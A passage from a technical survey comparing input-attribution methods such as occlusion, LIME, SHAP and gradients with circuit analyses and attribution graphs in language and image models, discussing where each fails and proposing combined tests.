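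Because one calculation produces both the scores and the routes, their agreement with each other is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues compared each with interventions. For the routes, they took 100 prompts, started from the heads in Wang's circuit and ranked the earlier heads by the credit they received:

| Connection in the circuit | Median rank | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries | 1 | 100% |
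| Duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads' values | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to the S-inhibition heads' values | 2 | 96% |
| Previous token heads to the induction heads' keys | 3 | 98% |

The match is good and extends to the type of connection. The S-inhibition heads rank first among the inputs to the name movers' queries but only tenth among the inputs to their keys, as path patching would suggest. However, confirming a circuit this way is easier than discovering one. The search started from heads whose roles were already known, and each group's rank is that of its highest-ranked head. The ranking also left out the heads in layer 0, the first layer. Including them moves the S-inhibition heads down to third and the previous token heads down to seventh.

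The first layer was a general problem for the method. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on prompts with three different names, where there is no repetition to detect. Most of the circuit's later heads lost credit. One duplicate token head in layer 3, for example, fell from 4.4% of the credit reaching the S-inhibition heads to 0.2%. The heads in layer 0 kept their credit and appeared in nearly every ranking, with or without the task. Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias term that contributes to every prompt.

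Two of the layer-0 heads, 0.1 and 0.10, do belong to the circuit, as duplicate token heads. But head 0.1's share of the credit reaching the S-inhibition heads rose from 10.8% to 14.7% on prompts with no duplicate. A head can evidently carry information that the task needs and also contribute for other reasons, and the amount of credit it receives doesn't distinguish the two. The comparison that revealed this problem also required a second set of prompts, which UNPACK was meant to make unnecessary.

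The token scores conflict with perturbation even on the sign of a token's effect. For the preference for "John" over "Mary", UNPACK gave the first "John" 22.2% of the total positive credit and the second "John" 7.3%, as if each made the model more likely to answer "John". But the second "John" is the reason the model avoids that name, so replacing it should make "John" more likely, and its occlusion score should be clearly negative. The relevance-propagation methods in the same comparison also gave the second "John" positive credit, between 2.1% and 26.2%.

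Chen and colleagues expected this. Only the two occurrences of "John" support that answer, so they receive the credit for copying the name, which can outweigh the suppression. To detect the suppression, the researchers compared the result with prompts that had no repeated name. There, the name in the same place got 23.9% of the credit for predicting itself and 8.7% of the credit for predicting an unrelated name. The 7.3% is below both figures, so suppression had cancelled the whole advantage of being the same name. In three of five Pythia models, the credit was negative, at −18.1%, −39.6% and −29.3%.

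UNPACK did pass a perturbation test on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues set tokens to zero one at a time and tracked the probability of the model's original prediction. In all 300 sentences, this probability was lower on average when they started with the highest-scoring tokens than when they started with the lowest-scoring ones. A random ranking achieved this in 49% of the sentences. The test checks the ranking of tokens but can miss errors in the sign of their scores. One rival method gives only non-negative scores and ignores which output it is supposed to explain, yet it did almost as well, with an average gap in probability between the two orders of 0.084, against 0.085 for UNPACK.

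### Compiled transformers as test beds

Planting a rule in a model determines which inputs matter but not the mechanism, and the Mary circuit is an incomplete reconstruction. A compiled transformer would avoid both problems. *Tracr* (2023) compiles programs written in RASP into transformer weights, so the programmer knows what every component does. RASP is a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. Thurnherr and Scheurer's TracrBench supplies 121 such programs, written by GPT-4, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes another set of 86 with more realistic weights.

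No published study appears to have scored occlusion, LIME, SHAP or any other perturbation attribution on these models. This is odd, since *Tracr* cites the attribution tests of Zhou and colleagues.

On valid inputs, a compiled model computes the same function as its program, so occlusion with a valid replacement would give the same score for both and the test would be trivial. The test would be informative if the replacement were something the program doesn't define, such as a vector of zeros, or if it used a method like LIME, which combines many removals into one score per token. Gradient attribution might do badly for an unrelated reason. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that the standard compiled models use only hard attention, where a head's weights switch abruptly from one set of tokens to another. The weights are constant between switches,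 so a gradient would miss the influence of any token that acts by redirecting attention, as the second "John" does in GPT-2 small.

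## Attribution graphs and sparse features set against changes to the prompt

The nodes of an attribution graph include the prompt's tokens, so the graph implies a score for each token. Editing the prompt can test that score.

### Adding up a token's paths

In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the contributions that enter a feature add up to its activation, apart from a constant. A token's influence can reach the output through attention heads alone, or through a chain of features on the way. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, and the token's total influence is the sum over all its paths:

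$$T_i = \sum_{\text{paths } i \to \text{out}} \;\prod_{(s \to t)\,\in\,\text{path}} w_{s \to t} = \big[(I - W)^{-1}\big]_{i,\text{out}}.$$

Here $W$ is the matrix of all the weights, and the first weight on each path already includes the token's embedding. The matrix inverse equals $I + W + W^2 + \dots$, which covers paths of every length. Tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so before pruning, the output logit equals the sum of the contributions from the tokens and error nodes, plus a constant.

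The matching prompt change is an unusual form of occlusion in which a vector of zeros replaces the token's embedding while the attention patterns, the scaling factors in the normalisation layers, the errors and the set of active features stay fixed. $T_i$ is the predicted drop in the logit under this change. If another word replaces the token instead of zeros, the first weight uses the difference between the two embeddings to predict the effect.

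Under these conditions the output is a sum of token contributions, so occlusion and Shapley values with that baseline would equal $T_i$, as would LIME's coefficients if their number were not limited. The three can be compared on the real model without building the graph, and if they differ, the graph's linear account fails for at least some of those edits.

Some measures of influence ignore the signs of the edges. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), a study of image generators, divides the absolute value of each edge by the total absolute value of the edges entering the same node, then sums over paths. In the earlier toy model, $y = 3A - 2B + 1.5C$, this gives token $x$ a share of $5/6.5 = 77\%$ and token $z$ 23%, although $z$ has the larger occlusion score. Such sums are reasonable for deciding which nodes to prune, but they aren't comparable with occlusion scores.

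### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) studies two-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku using the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to the summary in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model first recalls the state that contains the city and then that state's capital. Later work found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

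This predicts what happens when the prompt changes. Replacing "Dallas" with "Fort Wayne" should turn off the Texas features, turn on Indiana features, and change the answer to Indianapolis. Replacing it with "Houston" should leave the Texas features and the answer unchanged. So with "Houston" as the baseline, "Dallas" should get an occlusion score near zero, however large its path sum is, because the two cities share everything the answer depends on.

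The Dallas graph contains only features that were active on the Dallas prompt, so it can predict that Austin will lose support but not that Indianapolis will gain it. Prompt edits are also limited, because a model that had memorised a capital for every city would pass both tests without representing the state. Testing the intermediate step therefore requires an intervention on the features.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran such interventions on Gemma-2-2B, using one city from each of the 50 states. They built a graph for each prompt and grouped its features under labels such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". Then, for a pair of states, they suppressed the first state's features, amplified the second's and checked whether the answer changed to the second state's capital. When they swapped Indiana's features for Minnesota's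 on the Fort Wayne prompt, the model's answer changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of Saint Paul.

Across all 2,450 ordered pairs, the swap worked 72.8% of the time. Swapping random features from the same layers worked 0.7% of the time. Swapping features chosen for their influence in the graph, regardless of label, worked 4.2% of the time, so the labels clearly help in choosing features. Labels written by people were available only for the Dallas graph. With Dallas as the target, swaps based on those labels worked for 38 of the 49 other states, and swaps based on the automatic labels worked for 40.

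These figures are weaker evidence for the two steps than they look. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo counted the best of seven combinations of city, state and capital features, and when the default strength failed, they searched for one that worked. They ran the same search on the random features, so the comparison is fair. But amplifying features that promote "Austin" would produce "Austin" even in a model with no intermediate step. Only swaps confined to the state features test that step, and the 72.8% combines those swaps with the others.

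Feature swaps rarely worked when the target was Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. Birardi and Paulo think this is because these states' capitals are often not the model's top prediction even without an intervention. If so, typing a city from one of these states into the prompt would often fail too, and in those cases the two methods would agree. The right standard for a feature swap is the model's own answer to the edited prompt, which may not be the correct capital.

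An arithmetic example from Ameisen and colleagues allows this kind of check. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a final digit of 6, the model answered 98, the right answer to 39+59. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, the answer to 36+56, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers, and one match and one answer that was off by one can't show that the features correspond to digits in the prompt.

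Input attribution can also explain a part of the circuit instead of the answer. For each neuron in its circuits, ADAG computes

$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i},$$

where $m$ is the neuron's activation and $x_i$ the embedding of token $i$. This is gradient attribution with a neuron as the output, and it can show whether a neuron labelled "Texas" depends on "Dallas". Labels alone may mislead here, since they usually come from the text where a neuron fires. In a random sample of neurons, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the influence came from further back.

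### Influence that works through attention

Freezing the attention patterns makes the graph linear but leaves out any effect a token has by changing where the heads attend. In the graph for the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", "National" has almost no influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns, perhaps because the model has to account for the N already in the prompt. Changing the word would test this, since the probability of "DAG" should move if they are right and hardly move if the graph captures the word's full influence.

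Nearly all the effect of replacing the second "John" with "Mary" passes through the S-inhibition heads, which act mainly by redirecting the attention of later heads. An attribution graph for the Mary prompt would therefore omit most of the influence of the token that decides the answer.

Feature interventions don't necessarily reveal that an attribution graph has missed an effect through attention. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns at their original values during interventions, as they do in the graph, so the prediction and the test both omit such effects. ADAG blocks gradients through the queries and keys, so its token scores omit them too. Birardi and Paulo let attention patterns change during their interventions, which makes their successes more convincing. They suggest that some of their failures occur because the graph holds attention fixed and the interventions don't.

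### Influence that ends at an error node

An error node represents the part of an MLP's output that the sparse features don't reproduce. This part depends on the prompt in the real model, but the error node has no incoming edges, so the graph attributes any influence a token has through the error to the error node instead of the token. Editing the prompt changes the error, and the graph can't predict how.

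Mazur and colleagues measured how much of this there is in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text in four steps, removing noise at each. The model processes text and image positions in separate streams, and each graph explains the activation of one feature. They divided the input to 86 such features by source, after pruning:

| Source of the input | Features in the text stream | Features in the image stream |
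|---|---|---|
| Earlier sparse features | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Error nodes | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Prompt or image embeddings directly | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Lost to thresholds and pruning | 6.5% | 11.9% |

The error nodes here also include features that the procedure found but didn't trace further. The shares cover only the last step into each feature, so a token's path sum can miss more of the influence. If error nodes accounted for 30% of the influence at each of three successive steps, about a third ($0.7^3 = 0.34$) would reach the tokens.

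For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo report that 53% of the influence from the tokens to the output passed through their 458 labelled features, and 30% through the 21 features in the version labelled by people. The share of the edges into each node that start from a labelled feature was higher, at 83% and 70% respectively. Losses that build up along a path would produce such a gap. An explanation in terms of Dallas, Texas and Austin can therefore be right about every feature it includes and still account for about half of the traced influence, or less.

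The same question arises for sparse feature circuits, which consist of sparse features and the causal links between them. Marks, Rager and colleagues described these circuits in 2025 and applied them to subject-verb agreement. The amount of the behaviour that a circuit's interpretable part recovers depends on whether researchers keep the reconstruction errors when they remove everything outside the circuit. If they keep the errors, part of the circuit's performance may come from activity that nobody has interpreted.

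### A replacement model with the right outputs

The local replacement model stores the errors from a single prompt, so its behaviour on an edited prompt depends on how well the sparse features stand in for the MLPs. Published measures of this vary widely. Ameisen and colleagues reached a 50% match, while *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.7% for Qwen-3 0.6B, a small model, on prompts about storing and retrieving facts from conversations. Those prompts end in a fixed format, which probably makes the next token easier to match.

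Even the 98.7% did not guarantee that the graphs would find features that affect the model's choice. Mao and colleagues traced how the model extracts a fact, decides whether to store it, and answers from stored facts. They removed the ten features that recurred most in each set of graphs and measured how much more this changed the probability of the model's choice than removing random features did. The difference was 0.259 for the storage decision, but only 0.004 for extracting and 0.012 for answering, both indistinguishable from zero. In the 4-billion-parameter version of the model, all three differences were large, between 0.374 and 0.697.

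The small model may spread these two operations over many features, so removing ten has little effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the difference for extracting facts similarly grew from 0.224 with ten features to 0.358 with a hundred. The influence may also run through attention, which Mao and colleagues held fixed when they traced the graphs. Either way, the replacement model's output was nearly always right, but its graphs did not identify a small set of features that the original model depended on.

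Mazur and colleagues tested their graphs against the original image model more systematically. They took the 30 features in each graph with the most influence on the others. They removed each one in the original model, allowing attention to change in response, and measured how much the other 29 changed. Across the 870 pairs of features per graph, they then correlated these changes with the influence the graph predicted. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. They report that Ameisen and colleagues found a mean of 0.72 in a similar test on a language model.

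These correlations are high compared with most in this field, but the test is easier than a prompt edit. It uses absolute values on both sides, so it doesn't penalize a graph for predicting an increase where removal caused a decrease. It also changes one feature at one position, whereas a new word changes many features at once. Graphs for the text features were less accurate even though their sparse features accounted for far more of the input (84% against 46%), so smaller error nodes don't necessarily make a graph more accurate.

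The same holds for the replacement model's output. Mazur and colleagues repeated the procedure on two other image models. They replaced every MLP they had trained a transcoder for, then compared the final images in the compressed form that the models work with.

| Model | Similarity of replacement and original output | Median correlation between predicted and measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 0.78 | 0.69 |
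| FLUX.1[dev] | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium | 0.92 | 0.57 |

The replacement model with the most accurate output has the least accurate graphs. Three models are too few to show that one causes the other, and the similarity scores aren't strictly comparable because the models use different compressed forms. Still, the table shows that a close match in output doesn't reliably indicate whether a graph will predict the effects of interventions.

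Two of their experiments come close to testing the graphs by changing the prompt. In one, they swapped the objects in "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right". The graph for a feature that responds to red contained features for "left" with the original prompt and features for "right" after the swap, as expected if the model ties the position to the red object. In the other, the graphs attributed about 90% of the influence to the text stream at the first step and 5% at the fourth. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of 36 images, and suppressing them during the last two removed it from none. The corresponding prompt edit would change "cat" to another word halfway through, and the graphs predict that this would have almost no effect.

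### One added word

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, combined prompt changes with attribution graphs on the same questions. They added one word to the end of each of 900 questions about science, mathematics and other school subjects. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or an insult of one of three strengths. None of these words should affect the answer, but the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B fell from 24.4% to 15.7% with random words and 15.6% with the strongest insults. Requiring the models to answer in a single token probably made them more fragile, since the effects were smaller and mostly not significant with free-form answers.

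For three small models, Shimgekar and colleagues then built a graph for each version of a question. They called the quarter of features whose activation varied least between versions *core* and the quarter whose activation varied most *variant*. On the science questions, adding a random word raised the influence of variant features on the answer by 55% and lowered that of core features by 26%. With the strongest insults, the rise was 70% and the drop was 24%. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added words draw computation away from stable reasoning.

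That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the same prompts were used to define the two groups and to measure the change. A feature that is active only when the word "banana" appears counts as variant for that reason, so its activation is bound to rise when the word is added. Influence is a fairer measure because it was not used to select the groups, though it depends partly on activation. On average, influence changed by 40% for core features, 45% for randomly chosen features and 49% for variant features. These differences are small, and on one of the three sets of questions the variant features changed less than the core ones. The effect sizes on the science questions are also tiny, about a tenth of a standard deviation or less.

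The replacement models' accuracy stayed within 4.7 percentage points of the originals' for every type of added word. The models may still differ more than this suggests. For a model that gets 24% of the questions right, 4.7 points would be about a fifth of its correct answers, and two models with the same accuracy can get different questions right.

Their data could support a better test. If the shift towards variant features explains the errors, it should be much weaker in LLaMA-3.2-1B, another of the three models, than in Gemma, because LLaMA's accuracy did not fall significantly with any type of word. The graphs also contain a path sum for the added word itself, and one could compare this, question by question, with how far the word moved the logit of the right answer.

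### Features that a probe reads

Both the variant features and the features that activate for "Texas" show that the activations reflect something in the prompt, but the model may not use that information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a scale and places the success of a *probe*, a classifier that reads a property from the activations, near the bottom. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behaviour.

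*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with instructions to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly. One ranking used the alignment between each feature's direction and a probe that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The other used the gradient of the difference between the logits for "True" and "False" with respect to the feature's activation. The rankings shared two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. That is far more overlap than chance would give, but the rank correlation over all features was only 0.10.

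They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer flipped:

| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Chosen for alignment with the probe and strength of activation | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Highest in alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest in gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so removing 16 features that were high in both rankings had two thirds of that effect. The top features from either ranking alone did about equally badly, so these results don't show that the gradient finds what the model uses and the probe doesn't. Neither ranking is based on how active a feature is, and removing a barely active feature changes little, however steep the gradient. The set that did best was chosen with activation taken into account.

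In one of the study's runs, with 800 statements, removing the features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The removal pushed the model towards "False" without making it honest, so a flipped answer alone isn't evidence of honesty. All the tests used the instruction to answer incorrectly, so they don't show which features change when the prompt asks for the truth instead. Changing the instruction in this way would be the natural input-side counterpart to removing the features. If the 16 features carry the effect of the instruction, changing it should change their activations, and restoring the old values should partly reverse the change in the answer.

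### Scoring the tokens both ways

The studies above test graphs with feature interventions, gradients or added words. A more direct experiment would calculate the path sum of every token and compare it with occlusion, LIME and SHAP scores, using the same prompts and the same logit difference as the output. The *circuit-tracer* software already computes the direct effect of every token and error node on every feature and logit, and the path sums can be calculated from these effects.

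A single correlation between the two lists would say little about why they differ. Four runs for each token would separate the causes described above, if all of them use a vector of zeros as the baseline:

1. Zero the token's embedding in the original model and let everything respond. The drop in the output is the occlusion score, $O$.
2. Do the same with the attention patterns and normalisation factors held at their original values. Call the drop $F$.
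3. Zero the embedding in the local replacement model, with the errors fixed but the features free to switch on and off. Call the drop $R$.
4. Take the path sum $T$ from the graph, where the set of active features is fixed too.

The total disagreement then splits exactly:

$$O - T = (O - F) + (F - R) + (R - T).$$

The first term is the influence through attention and normalisation, the second comes from errors that change with the prompt, and the third comes from features that cross their thresholds. For "National" in the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' explanation predicts that $O - F$ will be large and the other two terms small.

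The choice of prompts matters as much as the runs. The two methods should agree fairly well on the Dallas prompts, at least for the city, but not on the Mary prompt in a model with suitable transcoders. Testing on models with planted rules would add known answers, and might show why circuit tracing gave Zhong and colleagues no reliable benefit. Path sums from a different prompt of the same form would provide a chance level.

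Zeros are a poor baseline for judging what a word contributes, so the experiment should also replace words with other words. Replacing "Dallas" with "Houston" should move the occlusion score towards zero, because both cities are in Texas. The test would show whether the path sum, recalculated with the difference between the two embeddings, does the same. LIME and SHAP would further test the linear account, because they remove several tokens at once. In the Dallas prompt, "capital" and "Dallas" probably each add little support for "Austin" without the other. If so, occlusion would give each word most of the credit, while SHAP would divide the credit between them, and no sum of fixed paths can reproduce that difference.

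## Errors of input perturbation that an internal analysis can expose

An occlusion score of zero can mean that the model ignores a word, or that another word supplies the same information. Let $y = \max(x_1, x_2)$, where each input is 1 if present and 0 if removed. Suppose both are present. Removing either one leaves $y$ at 1, so both score zero, although removing both would lower $y$ to 0. *MaxShapley* (2025), which studies how to credit the sources behind an AI-generated search answer, points out that when two sources contain the same evidence, this method gives too little credit to both.

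### Inputs that duplicate or depend on each other

The table compares this function with two others that also rise from 0 to 1 when both inputs are present.

| Output $y$ | Drop when $x_1$ is removed (occlusion) | Rise when $x_1$ is added to an empty input | Shapley value of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$: either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$: each adds its share | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
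| $\min(x_1, x_2)$: both are needed | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

With two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of the other two columns, so it is the same in all three rows. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the first row, with two identical models in place of the inputs, to prove that Shapley values can't detect redundancy. Occlusion distinguishes the three functions, but it can't distinguish a redundant input from an irrelevant one. LIME also gives 1/2 in the first row if all four combinations get equal weight, and its score falls towards zero as the prompt with both inputs missing gets less weight.

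The first and last rows both involve interactions. When inputs are 0 or 1, $\min(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ and $\max(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, so redundancy is an interaction with a negative sign. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* that fourteen methods differ mainly in how they divide such terms among the inputs. In their example, a classifier's score for "study room" is $3\,\text{book} + 2\,\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}$, which is 5 when all three objects are present. Occlusion gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each. These add up to 9 because each object gets full credit for the joint term. The Shapley value splits that term equally, giving 3.67, 0.67 and 0.67. Deng and colleagues consider this split fairer, but only the occlusion scores match how much the classifier's score drops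 when one object is removed.

Neither list of scores shows which inputs interact. *SPEX* (2025) searches for interactions directly, relying on the fact that a few interactions often drive a language model's output. The computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs $n$, whereas popular methods for finding interactions among up to $d$ inputs need on the order of $n^d$ steps.

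An internal analysis can narrow the search by finding the component, C, that reads both inputs of the max function. Patching C with its activation from a prompt that lacks both inputs brings the output to 0, and tracing what C reads identifies the pair to remove together. Without this analysis, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs to try. The counterfactual prompt must lack both inputs because removing only $x_1$ leaves C's activation unchanged, so the patch would have no effect.

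Redundancy can hide components as well as words. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections in a circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates, which correspond to the min, max and average in the table. As with single components, noising misses part of each OR gate and denoising misses part of each AND gate, while both find ADDER gates. Attribution patching in the noising direction misses OR gates entirely. Comparing the results of both directions separates the three types, provided that the two searches are equally sensitive. Comparing the first two columns of the table separates the same three types for tokens.

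Some redundancy does not show up in any score in the table. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and a head copies it from the first passage but would copy it from the second if the first were missing. Deleting passages gives the same results as for a model that always combines the two. Path patching would distinguish these models, because in the first model, replacing the fact the head reads from the first passage would change the answer, but replacing the fact in the second would not. Putting a false fact into one passage at a time could also show this, but nothing in the deletion scores indicates that this is worth trying.

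### Prompts the model never meets in use

A perturbed prompt may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the attribution score may partly measure the model's reaction to unfamiliar input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains why this depends on how the model was trained. A diffusion language model learns to fill in masked tokens, so it has seen the mask many times and learned to treat it as missing information. An autoregressive model learns to predict the next token and never learns to treat any symbol or vector as missing information.

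*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token, changing "He is a green hand" to "He is a [MASK] hand", and argues that this removes the word's meaning without creating unnatural inputs. That is plausible for a model trained on masks, but the masked input is more likely to be unnatural for an autoregressive model, which wasn't trained on them.

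Another remedy is to replace the removed words with fluent text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) does this with a language model and reports ROC-AUC scores 34–135% higher than standard LIME's. (ROC-AUC measures how well scores separate two groups, here presumably relevant and irrelevant words.) The method also differs from standard LIME in which words it perturbs and how many samples it draws, so fluent text may account for only part of the improvement. Fluent replacements also introduce new content, as "Alice" does in the Mary prompt.

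A model can behave differently on perturbed inputs than on natural ones, so an attribution that is accurate for perturbed inputs may be wrong for natural ones.

Restoring the original outputs of components can show how much of an attribution score comes from damage caused by the perturbation. When another name replaces the second "John" in the Mary prompt, almost all of the effect runs through the four S-inhibition heads. Suppose a researcher instead replaces the embedding of that "John" with zeros, then restores the original output of those heads. If the logit difference recovers as fully as it does after the same repair on a prompt with a natural replacement, the zeros mostly removed information about the name. If much of the drop remains, it reached the output by other routes, and the zeros probably disturbed something else. A sparse autoencoder could give a warning with less computation,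 since its reconstruction error should rise when activations move far from those it trained on.

This test works only if the internal analysis itself stays close to natural activations. Partly for this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in activations from a second prompt rather than setting them to zero.

### What stands in for the missing word

Even when the baseline is natural, the choice of baseline determines what the score measures. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Sturmfels and colleagues in which most features' integrated gradients scores had a different sign with a zero baseline than with a mean baseline, for the same model and input. There appears to be no comparable measurement for language models from 2025 or 2026.

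*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids choosing a single replacement by averaging over the whole vocabulary. For a response $r$ to a prompt $x$, the score of token $x_i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(r \mid x)}{\sum_t q_i(t)\; p(r \mid x_{i \leftarrow t})},$$

where $x_{i \leftarrow t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ in position $i$, and $q_i(t)$ is the probability of $t$ in that position given the rest of the prompt. The model's own next-token probabilities supply both factors.

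The sum in this baseline includes the original token, so it is at least $q_i(x_i)\,p(r \mid x)$, and the score can't exceed $-\log q_i(x_i)$. If the rest of the prompt makes a word 50% likely, its score is at most $\log 2$, however much the model relies on it. A low score may therefore mean only that the word was predictable. Patching the word's position with activations from a prompt that contains a different word would reveal the dependence.

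An internal analysis can also explain why two baselines give different scores. For example, the circuit for the Mary prompt explains why replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives a different score from replacing it with "Alice".

### Correlated inputs

When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model can learn to use either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, surveyed 77 public datasets and found that importance rankings were unstable in 68% of them when a model was retrained with a different random seed. If two inputs are interchangeable, their order can flip in up to half of the retrained models. In their example, a credit model's most important factor is income about half the time and debt-to-income ratio the rest of the time.

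These figures describe differences between models, and SHAP may be right about each model. An internal analysis could check this by tracing which of the two inputs, income or debt, each model's components use. If one model relies on income and another on debt, both rankings are correct, but it would be a mistake to treat either as a fact about lending.

SHAP can also credit an input that the model never uses. Suppose a model outputs $y = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data the two are always equal, both 1 half the time and both 0 otherwise. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output given the values of the inputs in $S$. It is 1/2 when no inputs are known and 1 when only $x_2 = 1$ is known, so each input gets a Shapley value of 1/4 at $(1,1)$. If the calculation treats the inputs as independent, $x_1$ gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0. The first result reasonably describes what $x_2$ reveals about the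 output, but it is misleading about how the model works. Patching would find no route from $x_2$ to the output.

### Noise in the scores and in the text

LIME and SHAP usually test a random sample of the possible perturbations, so their scores vary between runs. *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, compared 30 resampled sets of SHAP scores with a fixed set and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.96. Two vectors of equal length with this similarity differ by about 28% of their length, which is enough to reorder many of the smaller scores. The scores added up to the output almost exactly, so checking their sum would not have revealed this variation.

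Attribution scores can also change when the input changes slightly. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) added small amounts of noise to images of digits. The classifier's probabilities barely changed, but some explanations changed dramatically, especially those from LIME and occlusion. They concluded that perturbation methods were less stable than gradient methods, but also asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't. An internal analysis can help answer this by comparing how the model processes the two images. If the same components carry the same signals for both, the instability comes from the attribution method. The change in the explanation may be justified if different components take over.

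Text generation adds more randomness. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that the Shapley value assumes a deterministic model, so its guarantees may fail when the model samples its answers. A word with no influence can get a non-zero score just because two answers happened to differ. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, address this by resampling. They measure how similar the original prompt's answers are to one another and to the altered prompt's answers. They count a word as important only if the two similarities differ by more than chance would explain.

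The number of outputs needed can be large. If a property appears in about half of the outputs, the difference between two averages of 100 outputs has a standard error of 0.07, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 5,000 outputs from each prompt. Repeating the measurement is the simplest way to detect sampling noise and requires no internal access. An internal analysis of one fixed text can still help because it involves no sampling. If it shows no route from a word to the tokens that determine the property, a small effect of that word in the samples is probably noise.

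### How much input attributions disagree with one another

The amount of disagreement between input attributions is a useful baseline for any comparison with an internal analysis. When Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on a recurrent network that sorts news articles by topic, LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause of this disagreement, because they ran the sampling methods either until the scores settled or with many more samples than earlier work recommended.

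The correlations of about 0.2 that Bogdan and colleagues found between resampling and attention are not unusually low, since Kernel SHAP sometimes agrees no better with another input attribution on the same text. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, and one scored words while the other scored sentences.

How closely attribution methods agree depends greatly on whether they score regions of an image or single pixels. On images divided into regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001.

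Practitioners have no standard way to settle such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into them. In 86% of the responses to a separate user study, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

### What the impossibility theorem says

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one input each, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover occlusion, which is not complete because its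 scores can fail to add up to this difference, as they do for the max and min functions.

The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output responds when one input moves within a certain range, for example whether a higher income would raise the chance of a loan. They must decide between two possible behaviours using only the attribution scores. Let specificity be the chance of recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model that has it. Then

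$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour within the range with any function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption. The proof changes the model outside the range while keeping its behaviour within the range the same. This shifts the model's average over the baseline and can give the input any score, so a rising function and a falling one can receive identical scores.

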